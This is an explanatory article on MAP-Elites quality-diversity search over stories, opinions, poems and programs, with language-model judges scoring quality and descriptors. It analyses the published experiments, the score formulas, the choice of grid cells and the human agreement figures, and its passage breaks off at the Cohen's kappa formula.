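# Language-model judges that score quality and diversity in MAP-Elites text search

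## What MAP-Elites search does and why it needs a judge for text

MAP-Elites is a search algorithm that returns a collection of good solutions of different kinds, whereas most search algorithms return a single best one. The name is short for "Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites", and Mouret and Clune (2015) gave the first detailed account of the algorithm in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It is one of the quality-diversity algorithms, whose goal Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) describe in *Quality Diversity* as a collection that is as varied as possible and in which every member performs as well as it can. Researchers first ran such searches on robots and neural networks. Since 2023, some have run them on stories, opinion pieces and poems, using a language model, called a judge, to evaluate each text.

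A problem that Mouret and Clune took from earlier work on soft robots shows why it is useful to collect many kinds of solution. The designers could build robots from four materials, one of them stiff like bone, but their search hardly ever used the bone. They could have added points for bone to the score, but nobody knew how many points were right, and too many would have produced robots with too much bone. Mouret and Clune instead spread the search across different amounts of bone and then looked at the best robot for each amount. An editor who wants to see both a good sad ending and a good happy one is in much the same position, since it would be odd to decide beforehand how many points sadness is worth.

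### One iteration of the search

The user first chooses a measure of quality, called fitness, and one or more axes along which solutions should differ. In Mouret and Clune's robot example, quality is speed and the axes are height and weight. The user divides each axis into intervals or categories, and their combinations form a grid of cells called the archive. A candidate's value on an axis is its descriptor, and its descriptors together determine its cell. The best candidate found so far for a cell is that cell's elite.

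After placing a first batch of candidates in the archive, the algorithm repeats five steps until the budget of time or computation runs out:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and take its elite as the parent.
2. Vary the parent to make a new candidate.
3. Measure the new candidate's quality and its descriptors.
4. Find the cell that matches those descriptors.
5. Keep the candidate if that cell is empty or if its quality beats the occupant's, and throw the loser away.

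A candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell. A slow but very tall robot survives, however fast the short ones are, until the search finds a faster robot of the same height and weight. The search also picks parents from all filled cells with equal probability, so it does not concentrate on cells that already score well.

Search in one cell can also improve another, because a changed copy of one cell's elite may land in a different cell. Mouret and Clune traced how often this happened in a search over small neural networks. Most elites had parents from nearby in the archive, but the full ancestries of four randomly chosen elites ran through many distant regions. In the same experiment, MAP-Elites found a better single network than a conventional evolutionary algorithm did, even though the conventional algorithm had no other goal. Mouret and Clune called their paper a preliminary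 draft and planned to rerun its experiments, so the size of these advantages is less certain than the mechanism.

### A small archive of stories

Suppose the axes are genre (romance or horror) and ending (happy or tragic), so the archive has four cells. A judge scores each story's quality from 1 to 10 and labels its genre and ending. The search starts with two texts and then generates three more.

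| Candidate | Parent | Filed under | Judged quality | What happens | Coverage | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a widow marries a ferryman | none | romance, happy | 6 | kept, the cell was empty | 1 of 4 | 6 |
| B: divers wake something in a wreck | none | horror, tragic | 5 | kept, the cell was empty | 2 of 4 | 11 |
| C: A again, with a better quarrel | A | romance, happy | 8 | replaces A | 2 of 4 | 13 |
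| D: B again, told by the captain | B | horror, tragic | 4 | discarded, B scores higher | 2 of 4 | 13 |
| E: C again, but the ferryman is lost at sea | C | romance, tragic | 3 | kept, the cell was empty | 3 of 4 | 16 |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one text. Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, because some combinations may not exist. For example, a robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible. In the table, the denominator is all four cells. The happy horror story is still missing at the end, and the archive alone doesn't show whether such a story is impossible or the search failed to produce one.

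The quality-diversity (QD) score is the sum of the elites' quality over the whole archive. Pugh and colleagues write it as Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ for an archive of t cells, where Qᵢ is the highest quality found in cell i and an empty cell counts as zero. It rises when a text fills an empty cell or replaces a worse text. In the table, C adds two points by improving on A, and E adds three by filling an empty cell. The algorithm should keep E, which scored 3, and discard D, which scored 4, because a weak tragic romance is more useful to someone who wants variety than a second, inferior horror story. The archive's QD score is 16, but two stories with 8 points each would give the same score with half the archive empty, so the QD score should be read alongside the coverage.

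### From height and mass to genre and tone

Step 3 depends entirely on measurement, which is mostly routine for robots. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) searched for two-dimensional walking robots made of point masses and springs. They measured quality as the distance a robot travelled in a physics simulator. The axes were the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into 12 intervals, giving 1,728 cells. Anyone who runs the same simulator on the same robot will put it in the same place in the archive.

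A program can count the words in a story just as reliably, but few readers want the best story of each length. They care about genre, tone and how it ends. Simple formulas measure these poorly, and they measure a story's quality no better. A list of frightening words will find a lot of horror, but it will also pick up love stories set during a war and miss a horror story in which a child just keeps setting one place too many at the table. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, give romance versus horror as their example of a distinction that is very hard to capture in hand-written rules.

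People could measure a handful of stories better than a language model could, but MAP-Elites produces too many for them to measure. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations. A single run of the walking-robot search used 1,024,000. Bradley and colleagues used only 2,000 iterations per run on opinions and stories, but they repeated each run five times, which comes to about 10,000 texts for every method on every task. Each text needs a quality score and a descriptor before the search can add it to the archive or reject it.

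### How a language model took on three roles

Language models entered MAP-Elites search as a way to generate variations. Older methods varied a computer program by changing pieces of it at random, which usually breaks it. Lehman and colleagues instead used a model trained on edits that human programmers had made, and gave it a short description of the change to make. In a side test, they planted five bugs in a small program and tried to repair it in one step. Random mutation failed in all 100,000 attempts, while the model sometimes succeeded. The case for using a model is, if anything, stronger for prose, because random changes to the letters of a story produce misprints. In the robot search, however, the simulator still measured quality, and the descriptors were still physical quantities.

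The second role is judging quality, and other researchers had already used language models for it when Bradley and colleagues built their system. They added the third role, in which the model also assigns the descriptors. When language models fill all three roles, the search needs no hand-written measures, and a user can set up a new axis by writing a question in English. For opinions and stories, Bradley and colleagues used one model to write and another, fine-tuned for evaluation, to judge. In the poetry experiments, GPT-4 wrote, rated and classified the poems. In both setups, the same model assigned the quality score and the descriptors.

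There are two common ways to get a variation from a language model. The first is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few examples and the model continues the pattern. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) turned this into a general method in *Language Model Crossover*. They put several parents one after another in a prompt, let the model continue, and extracted new candidates from its output. The prompt doesn't have to include instructions about what to change. The second is rewriting, in which the prompt contains one parent and an instruction. For example, Bradley and colleagues gave GPT-4 a poem and told it to write a new one, inspired by the first, in a different genre and tone.

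Either method is useful in an evolutionary search only if the new text resembles its parents without copying them. If there were no resemblance, it would make no difference which elite the algorithm picked. Meyerson and colleagues tested for resemblance on strings of ones and zeros, where it is easy to measure. Given parents that were nearly all ones, a small model produced new strings closer to all ones than to all zeros, and the reverse was true for parents that were nearly all zeros. This toy case does not settle what happens over hundreds of generations of prose. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) argues that when programs grow alike over a long evolutionary run, the cause may be the scores that decide which ones survive or a bias in the model that writes them. The two are hard to separate in an ordinary run.

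Rewriting also raises a doubt about whether text needs MAP-Elites at all. Mouret and Clune observe that the algorithm is unnecessary wherever one can move directly from cell to cell, since one could then work through the cells in order. That isn't possible with robot blueprints, which have to be measured before they can be assigned to a cell, but one can simply ask a language model for a dark limerick. When Bradley and colleagues tried this with poems, asking directly for a randomly chosen genre and tone did about as well, by QD score, as the version of their search that named a target in its rewriting instruction. The judge is harder to do without than the archive, because something still has to check that the result is a limerick, that it is dark, and that it is better than the last one.

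### What a full archive may hide

Even with exact measurements, a full archive can hold many poor solutions. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on robots that had to drive through a maze, with 1,024 cells for the different sequences of directions a robot might face along the way. Most of the 20 runs came close to the maximum QD score of 1,024,000. Three fell well short, the worst at about 421,000, although they filled every cell. Many of those cells held robots that had driven around in a dead end and never left it.

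The low totals revealed the failure because Pugh and colleagues calculated the final QD score with a quality measure that the search never used. During the search, they measured quality by straight-line distance to the goal, which can make a dead end near the goal look good. For the final score, they used the distance along a path the robot could drive. An archive of texts scored by a judge usually has no second measure. The judge that picked the elites also provides the quality scores that make up the QD score, so a text it overrates raises the total.

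Errors in the descriptors do a different kind of damage. They can keep a weak text from competing with a better one, which inflates both of the usual statistics. If candidate E ends with a knock at the widow's door, and a careful reader would understand that the ferryman has come home, then E is a happy romance and the judge has misfiled it. Filed correctly, E would have competed with C, lost by 3 to 8 and been discarded. The archive would then show two kinds of story instead of three, and its QD score would be 13 instead of 16.

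A similar problem appeared early, in Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a May 2023 blog post by the German AI company and its collaborators about a first version of the method. The task was to write reviews of the film *Die Hard* that ranged from hostile to enthusiastic. A prompted model rated each review's sentiment. The quality score was cruder and measured only how close a review was in meaning to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". By iteration 500, one of the cells for positive reviews held the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard." It matched the reference phrase closely but didn't review the film. A prompted judge would probably have caught this, but Bradley and colleagues suspected that theirs missed subtler cases.

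Coverage and QD score therefore cannot show whether a full archive holds a varied set of good texts when one judge defines both quality and difference. Checking this requires evidence from outside the search loop, especially ratings and labels from people who don't know how the judge rated and labeled the texts.

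## How a judge's answers become a quality score and a place in the archive

MAP-Elites needs a quality score and a cell for each text, but a language-model judge produces words. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* uses two methods to convert the judge's answers. For opinions and stories, the search used the probabilities the judge gave to two possible answers. For poems, the judge wrote a rating from 1 to 10 and picked a genre and a tone from lists. Both the method and the wording of the questions affect what the archive's statistics mean.

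### The questions

| Text | Purpose | Question, in substance | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | quality | Is the text closely related to the topic of someone saying whether they like vegetables and plant-based foods, and why? | yes, no |
| Opinions | sentiment | What is the sentiment of this opinion on eating vegetables and plant-based foods? | positive, negative |
| Stories | quality | Is this a high-quality short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, with good flow, an interesting plot, and no repetition, titles or web addresses? | yes, no |
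| Stories | genre | What is the genre of this story? | horror, romance |
| Stories | ending | Does the protagonist succeed and live happily, or fail and leave the world or the characters doomed? | happy ending, tragedy |
| Poems | quality | How good is this poem on a scale from 1 to 10? | a number |
| Poems | genre | Which of these is the poem closest to? | haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick, hymn |
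| Poems | tone | Which of these is the poem closest to? | happy, dark, mysterious, romantic, reflective |

The "quality" question for opinions covers only the topic, not style, argument or repetition. One of the hand-written examples that Bradley and colleagues put in the starting prompt recommends vegetables and pulses for their nutrients. When a baseline method reproduced it word for word, the judge gave it 0.679 out of 1. The text is tidy but doesn't state whether the writer likes vegetables, which may be why it scored lower than many clumsy texts that kept repeating the topic.

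The story question is much closer to what a reader means by quality, but it combines several conditions in one yes-or-no answer. A gripping story with no politician and a dull one with both characters could get the same score, and a reader couldn't tell from the score which condition had failed.

The answer to the ending question depends on who the protagonist is. In one elite, a politician hires an assistant who turns out to be a spy, secretly records him and sends the recordings to a competitor. The judge placed this story well towards the tragic end of the scale, but one of its two human readers called the ending happy and the other called it neutral. The ending is bad for the politician but good for the spy, and the question doesn't specify which of them to consider.

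### From two answers to one number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After the genre question, a program can therefore read off the probabilities of "romance" and "horror" directly. Bradley and colleagues say that they based their scores on the log probabilities of the two answers, but they don't print a formula. The obvious candidate is the share of the probability that goes to one of them:

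s = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

Here a is the answer at the high end of the scale, such as "yes" or "romance", and b is the other answer. Suppose the judge gives 0.60 to "romance", 0.20 to "horror" and the remaining 0.20 to all other tokens. Then s = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the other tokens. Without that step, any probability the judge gave to starting its answer with "The" would lower s and place the story closer to horror.

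The formula can also be written in terms of the log-odds, L = ln(p(a) / p(b)). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a) gives the logistic function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

When the two answers are equally likely, L is 0 and s is 0.5. When L is 1, s is 0.731, and when L is 2, s is 0.881.

The published scores fit this function closely. The appendix prints scores for more than a hundred texts, and the same few values recur across dissimilar texts: 0.562, 0.622, 0.679, 0.731, 0.777, 0.818, 0.852, 0.881. These are the values of the logistic function for L from 0.25 to 2 in steps of 0.25. Such steps would appear if the computer stored the judge's raw scores at low precision.

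The formula is still an inference. One printed score is 0.730 where the function gives 0.731, and a few others are off by a similar amount. The program may have used p(a) alone, which would give almost the same scores if the two permitted answers had nearly all the probability.

Either way, the score measures how strongly the judge favours one answer, not how good or how romantic a text is. A quality score of 0.95 means that the judge is 19 times as likely to answer "yes" as "no". If the judge is almost certain to call both a competent story and a superb one "high-quality", both will score close to 1.

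Scores also bunch up near the top. Raising L from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the score, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. That is still enough to replace an elite, so a search can keep replacing elites for a long time while its headline statistic, the QD score, hardly changes. For example, a full archive of 20 elites that all score 0.95 has a QD score of 19, and raising every elite to 0.99 increases it to only 19.8.

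### Ratings and lists for poems

The poetry experiments used only GPT-4's written answers, so the method also works with models that don't provide token probabilities. GPT-4 gave the quality rating in one reply and the genre and tone in another. The five genres and five tones make 25 cells, and the highest possible QD score is 250.

When Bradley and colleagues asked for repeated ratings of the same poem, the answers differed by no more than one point. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that its ratings were right. The poems printed as examples all have ratings of 7, 8 or 9, so even a one-point difference matters, and a new poem could replace a cell's elite because of a lucky rating. Coarse ratings also produce ties, so the researchers changed the usual rule and gave a new poem with the same rating as the elite a 50% chance of replacing it.

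A poem's cell depends on how the judge classifies the finished text, even if the writer was instructed to produce something else. In one version of the search, GPT-4 received a target genre and tone for each poem, but sometimes chose different labels when it judged the result. It classified several poems as hymns although the search had requested limericks and the poems had a limerick's five-line verses. Bradley and colleagues suspected that religious imagery and the number of verses had led GPT-4 to choose that label.

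The lists of labels have no "none of these" option. The judge is asked which label a poem is *closest* to, so every poem gets a place in the archive, even one that fits no label. One of the printed examples is a romantic "sonnet" rated 7 that has only three lines, while a sonnet normally has fourteen. With a "none of these" option, the search could have discarded this poem or put it in a separate cell.

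A list of labels can include a middle option. In a side experiment on Python programs, the efficiency labels were "runtime", "balanced" and "memory", so the judge could label a program "balanced" if it favoured neither speed nor low memory use.

### Dividing the scale into cells

Each label from a list can serve as a cell, but a probability between 0 and 1 has to be divided into cells. The simplest choice is 20 equal cells, each 0.05 wide. Bradley and colleagues instead used 20 cells that get narrower towards 0 and 1. From 0.50 upwards, the first cell is 0.30 wide, and the next two are 0.10 and 0.05 wide, ending at 0.95. Above that are three cells of 0.01 and four of 0.005. The lower half mirrors the upper half, and the cells are numbered from 0 to 19.

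A story with a romance probability of 0.93 lands in cell 18 on the even grid and cell 12 on the uneven grid. Both cells cover the interval from 0.90 to 0.95. The even grid has only one cell above that interval, so the story counts as nearly as romantic as a story can be. The uneven grid has seven, which the search will try to fill with stories that the judge gives even higher romance probabilities.

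The boundaries therefore affect the search as well as how its results are sorted, because every filled cell is equally likely to supply the next parent. On the uneven grid, 14 of the 20 cells are for texts where one answer gets at least 95% of the probability, compared with two on the even grid. Once the archive is full, about 70% of parents come from these extreme cells on the uneven grid and about 10% on the even grid.

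The case for uneven cells is that a judge's probabilities don't rise steadily as a text becomes, say, more positive. The judge for opinions and stories was a 70-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned on many labelling tasks. It correctly labelled 96% of a standard set of film-review sentences as positive or negative. Such a judge may give both a mildly positive opinion and a rapturous one a probability close to 1, and an even grid would then put them in the same cell.

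Bradley and colleagues describe this as a calibration problem, but good calibration would not solve it. A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the texts it gives a 90% chance of being positive really are positive. A mildly positive opinion is still positive, so even a perfectly calibrated judge should give it a probability close to 1. The axis is supposed to show *how* positive a text is, but the probability shows how clearly the label "positive" applies.

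The researchers tested both grids on two tasks, and the results went in opposite directions:

- **Sentiment of opinions.** The uneven grid got a significantly higher QD score. On the even grid, most texts fell into the cells at the ends, and the middle cell stayed empty. The uneven grid also covered a wider range of views. Its elites ran from finding vegetables disgusting to preferring their taste to that of meat, whereas the most positive elite shown from the even grid praised their vitamins but called them a little boring.
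- **Genre of stories.** The even grid got a significantly higher QD score. On the uneven grid, most texts landed in the middle, and the horror half had few elites with high scores.

Bradley and colleagues concluded that the judge's probabilities track genre better than they track sentiment. That may be true, but the mix of texts could also explain the result, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Most opinions about vegetables are clearly for or against, while a story about a spy and a politician need not contain any horror or romance, so middling probabilities may be correct for such stories.

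A higher QD score also doesn't mean that the cells make sense to a reader. The score can rise just because the cell boundaries suit the texts the writing model tends to produce. In the genre test, the grid with the lower score had the more striking extremes. At one end, a killer planned to make a stew of the politician's organs, and at the other, the spy and the politician were secretly in love. Bradley and colleagues used the uneven grid in their main experiments, including those on genre.

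Some of the uneven cells may be too narrow to separate meaningfully different texts. If the judge's log-odds move in steps of 0.25, only one possible score falls between 0.95 and 0.96 (0.953), and only one between 0.96 and 0.97 (0.963). Two texts could then fall into different cells, and count as different kinds of text, because of a single rounding step.

### Texts that are neither, or both

The formula for s uses only the ratio of the two probabilities. The judge might give a gothic love story 0.45 for "romance" and 0.45 for "horror", and a story about a tax audit 0.01 for each, with the rest going to other words. Both stories get s = 0.5 and compete for the same cell, even though the second fits neither genre.

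The people who labelled texts for Bradley and colleagues could choose a third option when a text showed no element of either category, but the judge could not. To compare the judge's answers with the labellers', the researchers counted the two middle cells, which run from 0.20 to 0.80, as neutral.

In practice, small details often push texts that fit neither end of the scale out of the middle. In one opinion piece, the writer claims to have no opinion on eating vegetables, then notes that some people prefer a vegetarian diet and others prefer meat. It got a sentiment score of 0.378, which is in the neutral range. Another piece opens the same way but adds that the writer doesn't think eating vegetables is a better alternative to eating meat. It scored 0.029, far into the negative half.

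The even grid in the genre test shows how this can fill an archive. Near the end of the run, four of its elites had the same story, in which a spy breaks into a politician's home, steals some jewels and later comes back for money.

- In cell 0, at the horror end, the house has lead doors and anyone who tries to enter is shot.
- In cell 5, barbed wire surrounds the politician's mansions.
- In cell 10, there is only the burglary.
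- In cell 15, on the romance side, the politician becomes suspicious and starts to follow the spy.

All four stories scored 0.98 or 0.99 for quality. The archive stored them as four different kinds of story on a scale from horror to romance, but a reader would see the same burglary story with different security arrangements.

The uneven grid had a similar problem. One of its elites is about a politician called Harry and a spy called Jean, each trying to find out what the other is hiding. It was in cell 13, where "romance" gets at least 95% of the probability, but both human readers marked it as neutral.

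A two-ended axis works best when the ends are opposites and almost every text lies between them. Sentiment in a piece about vegetables comes fairly close to this. Horror and romance aren't opposites, since a story can have plenty of both or none of either. Two yes-or-no questions, one about horror and one about romance, would put stories with both and stories with neither in different corners of the archive. But with 20 cells per question, the archive would grow from 20 cells to 400.

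### Who chooses the axes

In all these experiments, people chose the axes, and nothing steers the search toward differences they did not name. Bradley and colleagues give the example of a search over horror and romance, which would not look for first-person stories unless someone added that as an axis.

They also tried five other axes for the spy stories. They ran each search only once, so small differences in QD score (out of a maximum of 20) may be due to chance.

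| Axis | QD score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Third-person or first-person narration | 16.6 | The pronouns changed as intended, but some cells near the ends stayed empty. |
| Historical or science fiction | 18.9 | The science fiction was obvious. The "historical" stories often had no clear period. |
| Spy or politician as hero | 19.6 | Every cell was full, but some stories left out the other character. |
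| For adults or for children | 17.7 | Adults got conspiracies and children got adventures. Two cells at the adult end stayed empty. |
| Poetic or formal tone | 12.7 | Many poetic cells were empty, and the texts in the others scored low on quality. |

The axis with the best score had an obvious fault. The quality question required both a spy and a politician, but one of the elites with a politician as the hero scored 0.81 without including a spy.

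On the historical axis, the judge must also choose between historical and science fiction, so a story can count as historical just because it contains no advanced technology. For example, nothing in one elite near the historical end points to a particular period. It had a quality score of 0.99 and closely follows one of the researchers' example stories, about a charming politician and a spy in the shadows.

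The poetic axis failed in a different way. One text in a poetic cell is a chant that begins "A walk of memories, a walk of grace". It mentions neither a spy nor a politician, and its quality score was 0.12. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the writing model struggled because its examples weren't very poetic. The quality question probably contributed too, because a text in pure verse is no longer a short story about two characters. An empty cell can therefore mean that the writing model is weak or that the axis and the quality question conflict.

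A user can add an axis partway through the search. In another experiment, Bradley and colleagues began with either genre or ending as the only axis and added the other after 1,000 of 2,000 iterations. They scored the results on the full grid of genre and ending. Adding an axis midway gave significantly better QD scores than keeping one axis throughout, and came close to the scores from using both from the start. The best single story also tended to score higher than when the search used both axes from the start, probably because a smaller archive fills up sooner, which leaves more of the search for improving existing texts.

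Replacing one axis with the other was less reliable. Switching from ending to genre helped, but switching from genre to ending made no notable difference.

Bradley and colleagues saw these results as a step towards letting a model such as GPT-4 invent new axes during a search and write the judge's questions for each one. But they chose both axes themselves, so while the results show that an axis added late in a search can be useful, they don't show whether a model would choose a good one.

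### Axes proposed by a model

Robotics research has gone further in this direction. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026), GPT-4o proposed the descriptors from a description of the task. The simulated tasks were grasping a mug, turning on a hot-water tap, opening a drawer and sliding a mug across a table.

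The researchers had GPT-4o list quantities to measure and, separately, moments at which to measure them. A quantity might be the gripper's position, and a moment might be the end of the movement. Each pairing of a quantity with a moment became a descriptor with its own grid. Each new movement competed for a place in every grid, and the search drew parents from all of them.

Searching with several sets of GPT-4o descriptors at once found more successful movements than searching with a single GPT-4o set or with descriptors written by experts. Garrabé and colleagues explain that the expert descriptors captured useful differences but produced grids that were hard to fill, while some of GPT-4o's grids filled quickly and gave the search more to build on. They expected the expert descriptors to do better on coverage in longer runs. They did not test several sets of expert descriptors at once, so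 part of the advantage may come from using many grids, whoever designs them.

Separate grids would also be attractive for text. Combining the five extra story axes into one archive, with 20 cells per axis, would take 3.2 million cells, while five separate grids would need only 100 in total. However, separate grids don't reserve a place for combinations, such as a first-person story for children.

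The robot results apply only partly to text, because GPT-4o chose what to measure but a simulator took the measurements. The researchers then checked success with a condition that GPT-4o had not seen. With stories, the same model might both propose an axis and place each story on it, and a vague idea such as "historical" could cause errors at both stages.

### Archives without axes

Some recent systems have a judge decide whether each new candidate differs enough from those already in the archive, instead of using named axes. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura (2026) used this approach for recommendations in *QD-Rec*. They credit 2025 systems by Dharna and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues as inspiration. Their system picks an item from a fixed pool, such as a company to buy or a paper to read, and a language model explains why it suits a particular person or business. The archive stores the item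 with this explanation.

Each new recommendation goes through these steps:

1. A program turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The program uses the embeddings to find the three most similar entries in the archive.
3. The judge reads the new recommendation alongside those three and decides whether it is novel.
4. If it is novel, it goes straight into the archive.
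5. If not, it has to beat the most similar entry in a direct comparison of quality, in which the judge doesn't know which of the two is new.

This avoids some of the problems with fixed axes. Nobody has to think of every interesting difference in advance, and a text that is neither horror nor romance doesn't have to be classified as one of them. But the judge still has to decide how different a text must be to count as novel, and the answer now depends on the order of arrival. A fixed grid always assigns a given descriptor to the same cell, but here a text that would be novel now may be redundant after something similar has come in.

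Ishida and colleagues report that their full method usually built the largest archive. The two simplified versions they compared it with use the same novelty check, so the comparison doesn't test that check. Archive size is also a poor substitute for coverage. A fixed grid has a known number of cells to fill, but the size of this kind of archive depends on the judge's bar for novelty, and a lower bar will produce a larger archive from the same texts.

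## Search experiments on opinions, stories and poems, scored by the judge and by people

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley and colleagues had the judge score every text in their archives and had people rate a small sample without knowing which method had produced each text. MAP-Elites search did clearly better than the simpler methods on the judge's scores, but people rated it about the same as a fixed prompt with no search.

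### Opinions and stories

A 13-billion-parameter model wrote the texts, and the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter judge evaluated them. Both models are old now, so the comparisons between methods matter more than the absolute scores. The four tasks were opinions sorted by sentiment, stories sorted by genre, stories sorted by ending, and stories sorted by both genre and ending. The first three archives had 20 cells each, and the fourth had 100, with ten intervals per axis.

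Every method started from three hand-written examples and produced 2,000 texts per run, in five runs with different random seeds. MAP-Elites search filled its prompts with texts from its archive. The four baselines chose their examples differently:

- **Fixed prompt.** The writer saw the same three examples in the same order every time.
- **Shuffled prompt.** The writer saw the same three examples in varying order.
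- **Random search.** Every new text joined a pool, and later prompts drew their examples from that pool.
- **Quality-only search.** The pool kept only the 100 texts with the highest judged quality.

None of these baselines used descriptors while running. The judge also evaluated their texts, and the researchers sorted the texts into the same grid and counted the best one in each cell. This produced an archive even for the fixed prompt, though any variety in it arose by chance.

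MAP-Elites search had a significantly higher QD score than all four baselines on every task. On the hardest task, genre and ending together, it averaged about 84 out of 100. Random search did worst overall, because weak texts stayed in its pool and served as examples for more weak texts. Quality-only search was not significantly better than the two methods that never changed their examples, and on genre it was often worse. Its weakness was variety, as its early texts were varied but the later ones shared phrases and a style. On the genre-and-ending task, it found the highest-scoring story more often than MAP-Elites search did.

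Bradley and colleagues also tried methods that look for variety without keeping an elite for each cell. One rejected any text worded too similarly to an earlier one. It covered more cells than several other baselines, but its texts scored poorly until the researchers required a quality score of at least 0.8 from the judge. Different wording is easy to produce, but it doesn't by itself make a story better or even a different kind of story.

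A second method, a form of novelty search, kept a text only if its descriptors were far enough from those of the most similar texts in the pool. With the same minimum quality, its final results on the genre-and-ending task were within the range of those from MAP-Elites search, although it improved more slowly at first and varied more between runs. On the other tasks, the quality threshold didn't help it, and MAP-Elites search still did better. Much of the benefit on the hardest task may therefore come from using the judge's descriptors, regardless of the rule for keeping texts.

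### Poems

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. Each method produced 200 poems in each of three runs. One baseline asked GPT-4 for a poem 200 times. Another had it rewrite the same starting poem 200 times, while MAP-Elites search had it rewrite poems from a growing archive.

| Method | QD score (maximum 250) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for poems | 76 | 67 to 85 |
| Rewriting the starting poem | 99 | 72 to 117 |
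| MAP-Elites search | 130 | 118 to 145 |

Bradley and colleagues report that the search's advantage is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05) on a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the scores. With three runs per method, six scores can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. If the test compared one method's three scores with another's, the smallest possible one-sided p-value was 1/20, or 0.05, which requires every run of one method to beat every run of the other. The search probably won every such comparison, but the test can't give stronger evidence with only three runs per method.

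Most of the gap in QD score seems to come from coverage. If the elites had an average rating of 8, a QD score of 130 would mean about 16 filled cells, a score of 99 about 12 cells, and a score of 76 between 9 and 10 cells. The search mainly found more combinations of genre and tone, but it left some cells empty, including some for limericks.

The search's advantage grew when GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the poems and GPT-4 judged them. With an older GPT-4 from April 2023, the version of the search that named a target genre and tone did better than direct requests, but with the newer GPT-4 it only matched them. The researchers warn that a model update can affect the writing, rewriting and judging at once.

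### A programming test with an outside measure

The researchers also applied the poem method to one programming problem. The program had to sort a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether the first and last numbers had an odd or even sum, without using Python's built-in sorting functions. GPT-4 rated each program from 1 to 10 and classified it by readability and by the kind of efficiency it favoured. This gave nine cells, so the maximum QD score was 90.

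After 100 programs each, the search had a QD score of 47 and direct requests had 43. Both filled six cells, so the four-point difference comes entirely from slightly higher ratings, about 7.8 per elite against 7.2. Neither method produced a program that the judge labelled "highly optimized". Of the search's 100 programs, 77 passed the problem's tests, compared with 78 of the 100 from direct requests.

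The search's programs used more varied sorting methods than the programs from direct requests. Bubble sort, a simple method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers, appeared in 95 of the 100 programs from direct requests and 47 of the 100 from the search. The search's other programs used insertion sort (20), quicksort (19), selection sort (12) or merge sort (2). This difference barely affected the QD scores because neither axis measured sorting method.

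The rewriting prompt alone, without the archive, might have produced this variety. It showed GPT-4 an existing program and asked for a different approach, while the direct request asked only for a creative one. Bradley and colleagues did not check this by repeatedly rewriting the starting program, although they had run a similar test with poems.

### Why the judge's own scores are weak evidence

In all the comparisons of QD scores, the judge that steered the search also graded the result. This affects the baselines less than it affects the search. The judge picks the best of the fixed prompt's texts for each cell, so the fixed prompt's archive will also contain some texts the judge overrates, but those texts never become examples for new ones. If the judge gives high scores to opinions that repeat the word "vegetables", the fixed prompt will produce such opinions only by chance, whereas MAP-Elites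 search can put one in its next prompt and get several more.

The same thing can happen with descriptors. If the judge treats any story with a candlelit dinner as a romance, the search will keep such stories in the romance cells and use them as examples to generate more. Coverage and judged quality may both rise even though readers find that the supposed romances are stories about blackmail that include a candlelit dinner.

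With the same number of texts, MAP-Elites search gets better scores from this judge across many categories at once. These scores don't measure whether readers would prefer the archive, so the researchers also asked people.

### The blind human study

For each method and task, Bradley and colleagues took the run with the median QD score and picked five elites spread along the axis, from cells 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19 or the nearest filled cells. This produced 28 sets, or 140 texts. Two of six annotators independently evaluated each text, giving 280 annotations. Fifteen sets came from MAP-Elites search and the four baselines on the three single-axis tasks, and the other 13 came from variants of the search.

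The annotators rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, based on its flow, plot, repetition and fit to the topic. They also labelled it as matching one end of the axis, matching the other end, or neutral. They saw only the texts and the instructions, but they were co-authors of the paper and selected colleagues. Hiding the method's name stops annotators from favouring it deliberately, but those who knew the project might have recognised its hand-written examples, and their tastes may have differed from those of ordinary readers.

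The two ratings of a text differed by 0.9 points on average. They were two points apart for 15% of texts and three points apart for 5%. If none were four points apart, these figures imply that the ratings were one point apart for about 45% of texts and identical for only about 35%.

### Agreement on labels

With the two middle cells counted as neutral, the judge matched an individual annotator's label on 73% of texts, the same rate at which the two annotators matched each other. It matched both annotators on 82% of the texts where they agreed, and on 95% of those where they agreed on a label other than neutral.

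These percentages imply that the judge erred mostly on texts that both annotators called neutral, which it placed towards one end of the axis. The annotators agreed on about 102 of the 140 texts, and the judge differed from them on about 18 of those. It matched 95% of the texts that both people placed at one end, so at most five of the 18 can be of that kind, and at least 13 must be texts that both called neutral.

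The overall figure could reach 73% only if the judge matched one of the two annotators on nearly every text where they disagreed. A random label would match one of them about two times in three. Many of these texts were probably borderline, and the judge chose a label that a reasonable person might also have chosen.

Some of the agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

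κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

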